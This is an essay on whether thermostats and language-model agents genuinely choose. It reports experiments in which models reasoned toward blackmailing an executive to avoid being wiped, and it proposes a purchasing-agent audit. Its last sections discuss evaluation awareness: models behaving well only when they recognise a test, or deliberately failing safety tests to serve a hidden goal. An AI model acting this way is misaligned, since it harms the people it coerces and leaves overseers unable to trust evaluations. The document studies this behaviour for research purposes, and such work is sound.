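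In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a model's reasoning matter. In their main scenario, a company's AI assistant learns from its emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They cut each one off before a given sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. Models often return to a deleted idea, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out.

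Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", made almost no difference to whether the model resorted to blackmail. They were also the easiest to remove, usually within four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. An observer who assumed the stated motive was the real one would therefore have misread the decision, although Macar and colleagues accept that a model could have a motive it never writes down.

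How an experimenter edits a model's reasoning can determine the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, but the blackmail rate hardly changed. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the same idea. This worked much better, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Models tend to ignore or quickly correct sentences they wouldn't have written, so an experimenter who only edits by hand could wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't affect the model's behavior.

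Resampling can mislead too, because the new sentence may mean the same as the old one. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning. Resampling a calculation sentence usually produced more calculation, while resampling a planning sentence more often produced something else.

Written reasoning can also affect a decision without revealing what affected the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 pieces of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence.

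Another of their experiments involved a model that decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They defined the effect of a sentence as

P(interview | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(interview | reasoning before it).

Remarks that a candidate was overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. When the researchers also changed the name on a résumé from one typical of a White man to one typical of a Black woman, the model tended to bring up different considerations. On average, these accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the name's effect on its decisions, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The result still suggests that the written considerations helped to produce the decisions, even though the text almost never mentioned what had prompted them.

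A model's decision can depend on its written reasoning without coming from a comparison of options. A sentence of doubt might put a model off blackmail much as a warning label puts people off a product, without the model weighing outcomes. The option-value test would be more informative, and an experimenter can run it here by editing the reasoning. Suppose a model is choosing the faster of two trains, and its reasoning lists one at 40 minutes and the other at 50. If the model is comparing them, changing the 40 to 45 should not affect its choice, but changing it to 55 should make it choose the other train.

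## Thermostats that learn and thermostats that plan

Researchers struggle to tell whether a language model compares its options, partly because nobody designed the mechanism that would do the comparing. Heating controllers are easier to judge because engineers know how they work. Some adapt to a reversed heater, and others compare schedules before acting, so we can ask directly whether either behavior counts as choosing.

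### Adapting to a reversed heater

A simple thermostat assumes that switching the heater on warms the room, so it fails if someone reverses the heater. In the early 1980s, the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system in a standard class without such an assumption. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts how Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture.

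Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give Nussbaum's 1983 idea in its simplest form. To apply it to heating, let x be the room's temperature minus the set point, and let u be the output of a heat pump that can move heat into the room or out of it. The room obeys

dx/dt = a × x + b × u,

where b is positive if a positive u warms the room, and negative if an installer has crossed the wires. The controller contains neither a nor b. It sets

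u = N(k) × x, where dk/dt = x².

The number k grows as long as there is any error. As it grows, the function N(k) swings between positive and negative values, further each time. *Funnel control* (2023) gives the example N(k) = k² cos k. While N has the wrong sign for the wiring, the pump drives the room away from the set point. The larger error makes k grow faster, so N soon changes sign and the pump pushes the other way.

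To see why this has to work, multiply the equation for the room by x and integrate:

x²/2 = x₀²/2 + a × (k − k₀) + b × (the integral of N from k₀ to k).

The left side can't be negative. But N swings so widely that if k grew without limit, the right side would eventually become negative, whether b was positive or negative. So k must level off, and it can do so only if the error shrinks to zero.

Suppose that a is 0, k starts at 0 and the room is 2 °F too cold. If b is 1, the error first grows to 2.2 °F and then falls toward zero. If b is −1, the error shrinks to 1.8 °F, grows to 6.7 °F while N has the wrong sign, and then falls toward zero. The same controller therefore works with both kinds of wiring.

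If someone crosses the wires after the room has settled, the next small error grows until N changes sign again, so the controller passes the changed-consequence test. Wiring that keeps changing is harder to handle. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a counterexample in which the usual choices of N fail, but *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) uses newer functions designed for this case. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) explains that fast lags in the equipment can also make the controller fail if the equations leave them out.

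The controller passes the test without representing what its actions do. Nothing in it estimates b, and k records how much error there has been but not what caused it. A steady draught that keeps the room slightly too cold will also push k up until N changes sign, and the pump will then cool the room for a while even though nobody has touched the wiring.

Kenton and colleagues' test, which makes a system's choice useless, would expose this. If someone disconnected the pump in a cold house, an ideal chooser would keep its policy, but this controller would go on reversing itself.

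### Comparing heating schedules

Model predictive control works in almost the opposite way. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Measure the current temperature and fetch the weather forecast.
2. Use a model of the building to predict the temperatures that a series of heating commands would produce.
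3. Find the series with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of the energy plus a penalty for temperatures outside the comfort range. The penalty grows with the square of the error.
4. Carry out only the first command, then start again with a new measurement.

Suppose a room is at 68 °F, and its occupants want it to stay at least that warm for three hours. An hour of heating raises the temperature by 2 °F, and an hour without heating lowers it by 1 °F. Heating costs 20 cents in the first hour and 60 cents an hour after that. At the end of each hour, the controller adds a penalty of 5 cents times the square of any shortfall in degrees.

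| Schedule | Temperature after each hour | Energy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the first hour | 70, 69, 68 | 20¢ | 0¢ | 20¢ |
| Heat in the second hour | 67, 69, 68 | 60¢ | 5¢ | 65¢ |
| Don't heat | 67, 66, 65 | 0¢ | 70¢ | 70¢ |

The controller starts heating at once, while electricity is cheap. A simple thermostat with its heater off and a tolerance of 1 °F would follow the second schedule, because it would not start heating until the room cooled to 67 °F.

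The planner also passes the option-value test. If the first hour's price rises to 50 cents, the planner still heats at once, but at 70 cents it waits. If the occupants go on holiday and set the penalty to zero, the totals become 20, 60 and 0 cents, and the heating stays off.

After the pump is reversed, a planner with a fixed model still predicts that an hour of heating adds 2 °F, so it keeps choosing schedules that would suit the old wiring. A planner that re-estimates its model from recent readings can recover. If the readings show that an hour of "heating" now lowers the temperature by 3 °F, the totals become $2.70, $2.70 and 70 cents, and the controller leaves the pump off.

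*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers, each run for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. One planned with a fixed model, while the other learned its model and reward function and kept adapting after installation. Compared with a constant set point, they saved 18.1% and 20.9% of the heat pump's energy respectively, but the margins of error were much wider than the difference between them. The learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. In both cases, a planner adjusted the set point of the heat pump's thermostat.

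Real planners usually use numerical methods to search a huge range of schedules, rather than a short list like the one in the example. They may never fully evaluate most of the schedules they reject. An engineer could do all the calculations in advance and store the results in a lookup table that would control the heating in exactly the same way.

### Accepting the planner as a chooser

If a chooser is a system that selects among options because of what each would lead to, the planning thermostat is a chooser. Nussbaum's controller isn't, because it responds to errors that have already happened and never predicts what another action would do.

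Adlam and colleagues set three conditions for agency that give the same result. An agent must build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. They add that deliberation requires copying, because the agent has to try each action on a separate copy of the current situation. The planner does this when it starts all three predictions from the same measured 68 °F.

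A thermostat's simplicity isn't enough reason to deny that it can choose, though many people will feel that it can't. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) discusses a similar problem in a theory of which systems have a point of view. It accepts that a simple learning controller might qualify, and declines to add a complexity threshold just to exclude such systems. That seems right for choice too, because a threshold picked to exclude thermostats wouldn't identify what they lack.

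### Asking for more

Kagan and colleagues express their requirement of changing rules in two equations. A rule T turns the input I into a response R, and a second rule G then uses that response to revise T:

R_t = T_t[I_t] and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

Nussbaum's controller seems to meet Kagan and colleagues' condition, because past errors change how it responds to the next one. A planner with a fixed model doesn't meet it, even though the planner, unlike the controller, compares options. The condition therefore excludes too much to be a condition for choice. It also admits an electronic component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity but has no goal. Kagan and colleagues can accept that, since they offer only a necessary condition.

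It is also hard to say when a rule has changed. Shi and Jones let occupants set how far, and for how long, a room may stray outside its comfort range. Their controller keeps a record of how much the room has strayed. When this is less than the occupants allow, the controller loosens its temperature limits to save energy, and when it is more, the controller tightens them. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, the average stayed close to the allowed amount or below it. We could describe the record as a memory used by a fixed rule, or the limits as part of a rule that changes. The controller meets Kagan and colleagues' condition only on the second description. We could also describe the number k in Nussbaum's controller in either way.

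In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) sets five requirements for agency: standing aims, perception of the situation, appraisal of its significance, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A system can qualify by meeting each one partially. A simple thermostat fails on appraisal because it only checks whether a reading, such as 66, is below a setting, such as 68. To count as appraisal, an evaluation must draw on something beyond the current input, such as memory or a predicted consequence, and must weigh how much the situation matters.

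The planning thermostat predicts consequences and appraises them, counting a shortfall of 3 °F as nine times as bad as one of 1 °F. Ferreira doesn't score such a device, but it appears to meet the other four requirements at least partially. So a theory that excludes the ordinary thermostat for lacking appraisal probably admits the planning one.

Ferreira's standard is too strict as a test of choice. A chatbot without memory falls below the minimum because its evaluations use only the current conversation, yet Ferreira describes its refusals and clarifying questions as "genuine choices". The theory is about agency that lasts over time, but a single choice doesn't need that, since someone with severe amnesia can still choose tea over coffee.

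We could also require a chooser to be able to revise its own goals. In a weak sense, the learning controller in Indiana already did this, since it learned its reward function. A stronger requirement, that a system reconsider its deepest goals in light of reasons, would exclude most animals and much of what people do. A shopper who picks the shortest queue is choosing, even if she has never considered whether saving time is worthwhile.

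Another proposal is that an agent must have a stake in its own survival. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) bases biological agency on the way organisms continually rebuild the parts and processes that keep them going. It adds that an agent anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. A thermostat gets its function from its user, while the parts of a cell work to maintain the cell that produces them. The paper treats this difference as one consideration among several and doesn't claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine.

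A stake in survival may explain where a system's goals come from, but it doesn't explain how the system picks an action. A simple thermostat whose circuits fail below 40 °F would have a stake in keeping the room warm, but it would follow the same three-line rule as an ordinary one. López-Díaz and Gershenson could object that this thermostat still doesn't rebuild itself, but a chess program can compare moves thoroughly without rebuilding itself.

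### Matters of degree

We could instead say that choosing comes in degrees. Ferreira sets a minimum for agency and, above it, measures how fully a system has the general features of an agent. A coding agent scores 56% and a game-playing agent that learns by playing against itself scores 50%. The thermostat, which is below the minimum, scores 22%.

The adaptive thermostat copes with reversed wiring without comparing anything. A planner with a fixed model compares schedules but can't cope with reversed wiring. The table below lists the criteria separately because a single percentage would hide this difference. The planner in the table has a fixed model, and the game-playing network is the one that plays Sokoban. Most of these systems have no published verdict on appraisal or changing rules, so those entries come from applying the stated criteria to what is known about each system.

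| Criterion | Simple thermostat | Adaptive thermostat | Planning thermostat | Lookup table | Overtrained rat | Frozen game-playing network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds at once when its goal changes in value | pass | pass | pass | depends | fail | fail | depends |
| Adapts when its actions have different effects | fail | pass | fail | depends | depends | depends | depends |
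| Represents options it doesn't take | fail | fail | pass | fail | depends | pass | pass |
| Compares options by their results | fail | fail | pass | fail | depends | depends | depends |
| Changes its rules through its own activity | fail | pass | depends | fail | pass | depends | depends |
| Appraises how much a situation matters | fail | depends | pass | fail | pass | depends | pass |
| Can revise its goals | fail | fail | fail | fail | depends | fail | depends |
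| Has a stake in its survival | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The simple thermostat meets only one of these criteria, and the overtrained rat fails that one. Turning down the dial affects the thermostat immediately, whereas the rat keeps pressing for pellets that have made it ill. This doesn't make the thermostat a better chooser. Its dial acts directly on its switch, so it can respond without the knowledge of consequences that the rat would need to pass the devaluation test.

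The rat's other results conflict because some criteria apply to the whole animal and others to a particular action. A rat that presses out of habit still learns and can still die. It compares options only if, as Dezfouli and colleagues suggest, it is choosing a whole sequence of movements, and it adapts only if it experiences the changed outcome when it presses the lever.

A lookup table with the right entries can pass the first two criteria, which concern only what a system does. It still fails the representation and comparison criteria, even if an engineer compiled it from a planner's calculations.

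The Sokoban network is frozen, but it is recurrent, and Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks among the systems whose rules change. We can call the activations it carries from one move to the next either a memory or part of the rule, as we can with the running account in Shi and Jones's controller.

A planner that re-estimates its model would pass every test the planning thermostat passes, as well as the test for adaptation and arguably the one for changing its rules. Someone who is certain that no thermostat chooses would then have to rely on the last two criteria. The controller that learned its reward function casts doubt on the first of these too, which leaves only the stake in survival.

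The language-model agent passes the test for appraisal, but its result on comparison is uncertain. Ferreira credits coding agents with partial appraisal because they check the risks of a consequential action and may then test it, narrow its scope or ask the user before going ahead. The option-value test examines whether the agent's choice depends on such a check.

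## How to audit a trained model

Whether a language-model agent meets most of these criteria depends on the agent and what it is deciding, so each case has to be tested. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers measure agents' characteristics and found no standard repository of measures. But a team can build an audit from the experiments on animals and networks, as long as it works out beforehand what a fixed response rule and a chooser would each do at every step.

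Suppose the model is an agent that buys cardboard boxes for a factory. The agent, its suppliers and all the counts are made up for illustration.

### Fixing the decision and the outcome

The agent can order from Alder, which charges $520 and ships from a northern depot that delivers in 2 days, or from Birch, which charges $400 and ships from a southern depot that takes 6 days. Each day without boxes costs the factory $50, and the prompt asks the agent to keep the factory's total cost low. The totals are

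- Alder: 520 + 2 × 50 = $620;
- Birch: 400 + 6 × 50 = $700.

The decision is which supplier gets the order. Both suppliers count as options because the purchasing software will accept an order for either. The candidate outcome is the day the boxes arrive. The team records the supplier named in the order and doesn't rely on what the model writes about its intentions.

The team should also write down rival outcomes, because a model may pursue a mixture of them. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes trading agents whose goal the researchers switched partway through a simulation. When the switch was the only pressure, agents whose stated goals drifted nearly always named a hybrid, such as a portfolio that balances profit against emissions. Here the obvious rival to fast delivery is a low price. The cheaper supplier is slower, so the two goals lead to different orders.

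The team also sets pass marks at this stage, before anyone has seen a result. Suppose it compares how often the model switches supplier after a change with how often it switches when nothing relevant has changed. The team could require a difference of more than 50 percentage points where a chooser should switch, and less than 10 where a chooser should stay. In both cases, the whole confidence interval has to meet the mark.

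Each test uses 400 scenarios with different products, names and prices. Running one scenario 400 times would only show how the model handles that scenario, and near-copies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Bush and colleagues made their 200 Sokoban levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones, so these levels provide less evidence than 200 separately designed levels would.

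### Can the model do the task?

Before testing any choices, the team asks fresh copies of the model where each supplier ships from, how long the boxes will take and what the total cost will be, and measures the share of correct answers. A chooser should do well, but a system that orders by a fixed rule might too, so this step can't tell them apart. It shows whether the model knows enough for a later failure to be evidence about how it chooses. Everitt and colleagues tested their models on single blocks before towers for the same reason.

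The copies of the model that answer these questions shouldn't also place the orders, because answering would prompt them to work out the costs before ordering. Suppose they answer correctly in 388 of 400 scenarios. If they had got the delivery times right but the totals wrong, the team could have given the model a calculator and tried again. The team mustn't look at the orders and then drop the scenarios where the model seems confused, since that would make almost any model look consistent.

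### Changing what the orders lead to

The agent learns about deliveries from two notices, one giving each supplier's depot and the other giving each depot's delivery time. To change the consequences, the team swaps the depots, so Alder now ships from the south and Birch from the north. The new notice contains the same words in a different order, and the catalogue doesn't change. Ordering from Alder now costs the factory $820 in all, and ordering from Birch costs $500. A chooser should switch to Birch, while a rule that depends on the suppliers' names, prices or positions in the catalogue will give the same answer as before.

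A system that follows the rule "order from whoever uses the northern depot" would switch too. So in other scenarios the team leaves the suppliers' depots alone and swaps the depots' delivery times, which should make a chooser switch but not a system that follows this rule. The team also runs scenarios with both swaps. These cancel out, like the changes to the ice and the cheese in the mouse's world, so a chooser should stay with Alder, while a system that reacts to any unfamiliar notice would switch.

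The audit measures the *switch rate*, the share of scenarios in which the model orders from a different supplier in the second run than in the first. Each run starts in a new conversation. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a randomly chosen half of the scenarios serve as controls, in which both runs use the same prompt.

The notices put the change in the prompt, which helps meet Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the system be aware of it. A harder version would leave out the notices, so the agent would have to discover the change from a log of late deliveries. If the agent failed only the harder version, that would suggest it had trouble noticing the change rather than choosing how to respond.

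### Making fast delivery worthless

For the devaluation test, the model places six orders in one session and sees when each delivery arrives. It then receives a message that the factory has closed for two weeks or, in control sessions, that the purchasing office has moved upstairs. The model places one more order and, like the rats at the unrewarded lever, gets no further feedback.

A slower delivery does no harm when the factory is empty, so a chooser should now order from Birch and save $120. A model that just follows a rule of picking the faster supplier will still order from Alder. The auditor must not add to the message that speed no longer matters, because the model could then order from Birch just by following a hint.

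### Cutting the link

The last behavioural test stops the choice of supplier from affecting delivery time. The team adds a notice saying that a dispatcher picks a depot at random for every order, whichever supplier sold the boxes, and then swaps the depots' delivery times as before. A chooser should pick the cheaper supplier both times, while a rule that picks the supplier with the faster home depot will still switch.

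Besides drawing lots, the team should cut the link by sending every order to the northern depot and then by sending every order to the southern one. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires the response to disappear however the experimenter fixes the result, so a model that still responds to the swap in any of these versions fails the test. The model must also have information about the cut, because otherwise it could sensibly go on ordering as if its choice mattered.

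### Calibration on reference systems

Before running the model, the team runs the same scenarios on *reference systems*, programs whose workings it knows. The simplest follow a fixed rule and must fail the test. Another calculates both total costs and chooses the lower one, and must pass.

| Program | Suppliers' depots swapped | Delivery times swapped | Both swapped | Factory closes | Delivery times swapped, depot drawn by lot |
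|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first supplier listed | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Takes whoever uses the northern depot | switches | stays | switches | stays | stays |
| Takes whoever uses the faster depot | switches | switches | stays | stays | switches |
| Compares total costs | switches | switches | stays | switches | stays |

Only the program that compares costs gives the right answer in every column. The program that looks for the faster depot gets the first three right, so a team that stopped testing after changing the consequences would have passed it. The first program gets the lottery right only because it never responds to anything, so the team should interpret that test only for a system that has already shown it can switch.

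If a fixed-rule program passes the whole audit, the scenarios contain a cue that gives away the answer, and the team should rewrite them instead of raising the pass marks. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which system produced them.

Calibration can also reveal that the pass marks are too strict. Suppose a chooser makes a careless mistake in a fraction e of its orders. After a change that should make it switch, it switches if it gets both orders right or both wrong. In the controls, it switches if it gets exactly one wrong. The difference between the two rates is

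[(1 − e)² + e²] − 2e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)².

Adding random mistakes to the cost-comparing program shows how many mistakes a real chooser can make and still pass the audit. With mistakes in 5% of orders, the difference is 81 points. With mistakes in 15%, it falls to 49 points, and a real chooser fails the audit.

The reference systems for the activation tests have to be networks. A network trained to copy one of the fixed rules can serve as the system that must fail. MuZero, which picks its moves by searching through a model of its environment, is a candidate for the system that must pass. Task scores can't replace these reference systems. Bush and colleagues note that model-free networks like theirs outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

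### The behavioural verdict

Write p₁ for the switch rate after a change, p₂ for the rate in the controls, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of scenarios. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Suppose the model switches in 168 of 200 scenarios when the suppliers' depots change places, and in 12 of 200 controls. The difference is 84% − 6% = 78 points, and the formula gives a margin of 6 points either way. The full set of illustrative results might look like this, with the lottery standing for the three ways of cutting the link:

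| Test | Switched after the change | Switched in controls | Difference in points (95% interval) | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' depots swapped | 168 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 78 (72 to 84) | over 50 |
| Delivery times swapped | 160 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 74 (68 to 80) | over 50 |
| Both swapped | 18 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 3 (−2 to 8) | under 10 |
| Factory closes | 134 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 62 (55 to 69) | over 50 |
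| Delivery times swapped, depot drawn by lot | 16 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 2 (−3 to 7) | under 10 |

The model passes because its orders depend on when the boxes will arrive, but only when its choice affects the delivery and the factory needs the boxes. None of the fixed-rule programs behaves like this. The result applies to purchases of this kind and is little evidence of how the same model makes other decisions, such as whether to delete a file.

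The model stuck with the fast supplier in 66 of the 200 scenarios where the factory was closed. It may have formed something like a habit over six orders, or it may have failed to infer that deliveries to a closed factory can wait. To distinguish these explanations, the team can ask fresh copies whether a delay would matter. It can also give the closure message to copies that have placed no orders. If those copies choose the fast supplier just as often, habit isn't the cause.

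The steps so far need only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can carry them out through ordinary paid access, provided the auditor controls the prompt and the purchasing software's replies. Outputs alone won't distinguish the cost-comparing program from a lookup table compiled from it. To look for the comparison itself, the auditor needs the weights or a developer who will run the experiments. Some services allow users to edit the model's written reasoning, but others don't.

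### Looking for the rejected supplier

The next step is to train probes to read each supplier's delivery time from the model's activations just before it orders. In the scenarios used so far, Alder was fast whenever Birch was slow, so a probe trained on them might seem to read Birch's delivery time when it was only reading Alder's, or the model's decision. The team therefore makes new scenarios in which each supplier's delivery time varies independently from 1 to 9 days.

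The test measures how much of the variation in delivery times a probe can explain on scenarios it wasn't trained on. A chooser should have worked out both suppliers' delivery times. A model that uses a rule to go directly from the notices to a name need not work out the rejected supplier's time, so its activations may contain nothing about that time beyond what is in the notices.

The text gives the two depots' times, so the team also needs a baseline, as in the Sokoban experiments. A linear probe given only the numbers in the notices can explain half of the variation in Alder's delivery time by predicting the average of the two depots. It can do better if the team trains and tests it only on orders that went to Birch, because Alder was usually the slower supplier in those. The baseline and the probe on the activations therefore have to use the same orders. Suppose that for rejected suppliers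 the baseline explains 76% of the variation and the probe on the activations explains 92%. The model then represents something about the option it didn't take that the baseline can't get from the numbers in the text.

A team that saved copies of the model during training can also check when the delivery times became readable and when the model began to pass the behavioural tests. If the delivery times became readable long before the model could pass, they would be less likely to explain why it passes. Bush and colleagues tested their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that its plans became readable at about the stage when it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

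### Changing one value

The team finishes with the option-value test, to check whether the model uses these delivery times. In the original scenario, Alder takes 2 days and Birch takes 6. The team changes the activations so that the model represents a longer delivery time for Alder, and leaves Birch's alone. A model that compares total costs should switch when

520 + 50 × d > 700, or d > 3.6 days.

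Raising Alder's time to 3 days should therefore make no difference, while raising it to 5 days should switch the order to Birch. If the model just picked the faster supplier, it would still choose Alder at 5 days, because Birch takes 6. After each change, the team uses the other probe to check that Birch's time still reads as 6 days.

The controls, as in Sokoban, are changes of the same size in random directions. Five is too few, because a delivery-time direction that was no better than a random one would still have the largest effect one time in six. With 19, the chance falls to one in 20. Another useful control is a direction that carries real but irrelevant information, such as the colour of the boxes.

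Suppose raising Alder's time to 3 days switches 15 of 200 orders, and raising it to 5 days switches 118. The random directions switch 14 on average and never more than 26. The change to 5 days therefore switches more orders than any random direction, and its rate is 52 percentage points above their average. But the interval for that difference runs from roughly 45 to 59 points, so its lower end misses the pass mark of 50.

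The team should report that as a miss. The model passes every behavioural test, and its activations hold delivery times for both suppliers, but the audit hasn't established that the model decides by comparing them. The change may have reached only one of several copies of the delivery time, as perhaps happened with GPT-OSS-20B's map. A sensible next step is to change the delivery time in several layers at once, using new scenarios and the same pass mark.

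### Obedience and familiar formats

Although the prompt asks the agent to keep costs low, the agent may still be choosing how to do so, as an employee does when her manager gives her a goal. The objection that the agent is only doing as it is told is stronger if the prompt also suggests the action. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), researchers gave shopping and travel agents values such as frugality and coded whether the final result fitted. Both taking the lowest-priced product and applying a discount filter counted as frugal. An agent might apply the filter because it associates discounts with the word "frugal", without comparing any products.

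To check for this, the team can change the goal and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If the new goal is to minimise emissions, and another notice gives the emissions from each depot, a chooser should order from the depot with the lowest emissions. The team can also leave the goal out to see what the agent does by default. The team should try several wordings of every instruction, since the shutdown experiments showed how much a sentence or two can change an agent's behaviour.

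A model may also behave like a chooser because it has read descriptions of how choosers behave. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) includes memorisation among the ways models recognise a test, as when a model recalls a published benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The audit therefore avoids levers, slot machines and mazes, and it should use invented company names that don't appear in any published version of the task. But the paper's title suggests that larger models rely more on context than on format, so they may still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test.

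### When the model recognises the test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its own tests of the model. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of them a score of 6 or more, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint.

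OpenAI's models show a similar trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a system card from the same month, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI had cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

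A model's recognition that it is being tested can skew the results either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A purchasing agent that doesn't believe the boxes are real may ignore delivery times, and will then look like a fixed rule. It may instead calculate costs more carefully than it does in ordinary use, and look more like a chooser than it usually is. Arghal and colleagues add that a model with a bad goal could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves that goal.

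Comparing matched scenarios partly controls for the model's suspicion. If the model is equally suspicious of both versions, suspicion alone can't explain why it orders from Alder in one and Birch in the other. It could still explain why the model worked out the costs in both.

Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" won't show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models represent being under evaluation, whether they say so, and whether changing that representation affects their behaviour, and found that the three don't always occur together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The effect may also be small in many models.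 *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models, only five of which had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. But that study is from 2025, and models have come to recognise tests more often since.

The team therefore has to measure the effect in its own model. The easy method is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But this comparison is only observational, and a clumsily written scenario could make the model both suspect a test and place a strange order. If the team has access only to outputs, a better method is to take records of real purchases, alter the notices in half of them and replay them all. OpenAI used a related idea for GPT-6 Astra, forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex.

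If the team has the model's weights, it can suppress the model's representation of being tested and repeat the audit. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes attempts to do this. The method needs its own reference system, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a suitable one. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The team again needs to test random directions as a control.

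If suppressing the model's representation of being tested lowers the difference in the first test from 78 points to 71, recognition accounts for little of the result and the verdict stands. If the difference fell to 20 points, the team could limit its report to how the model behaves when it recognises a test, or decline to give a verdict, as one outside evaluator did when a model appeared to recognise its alignment assessment.
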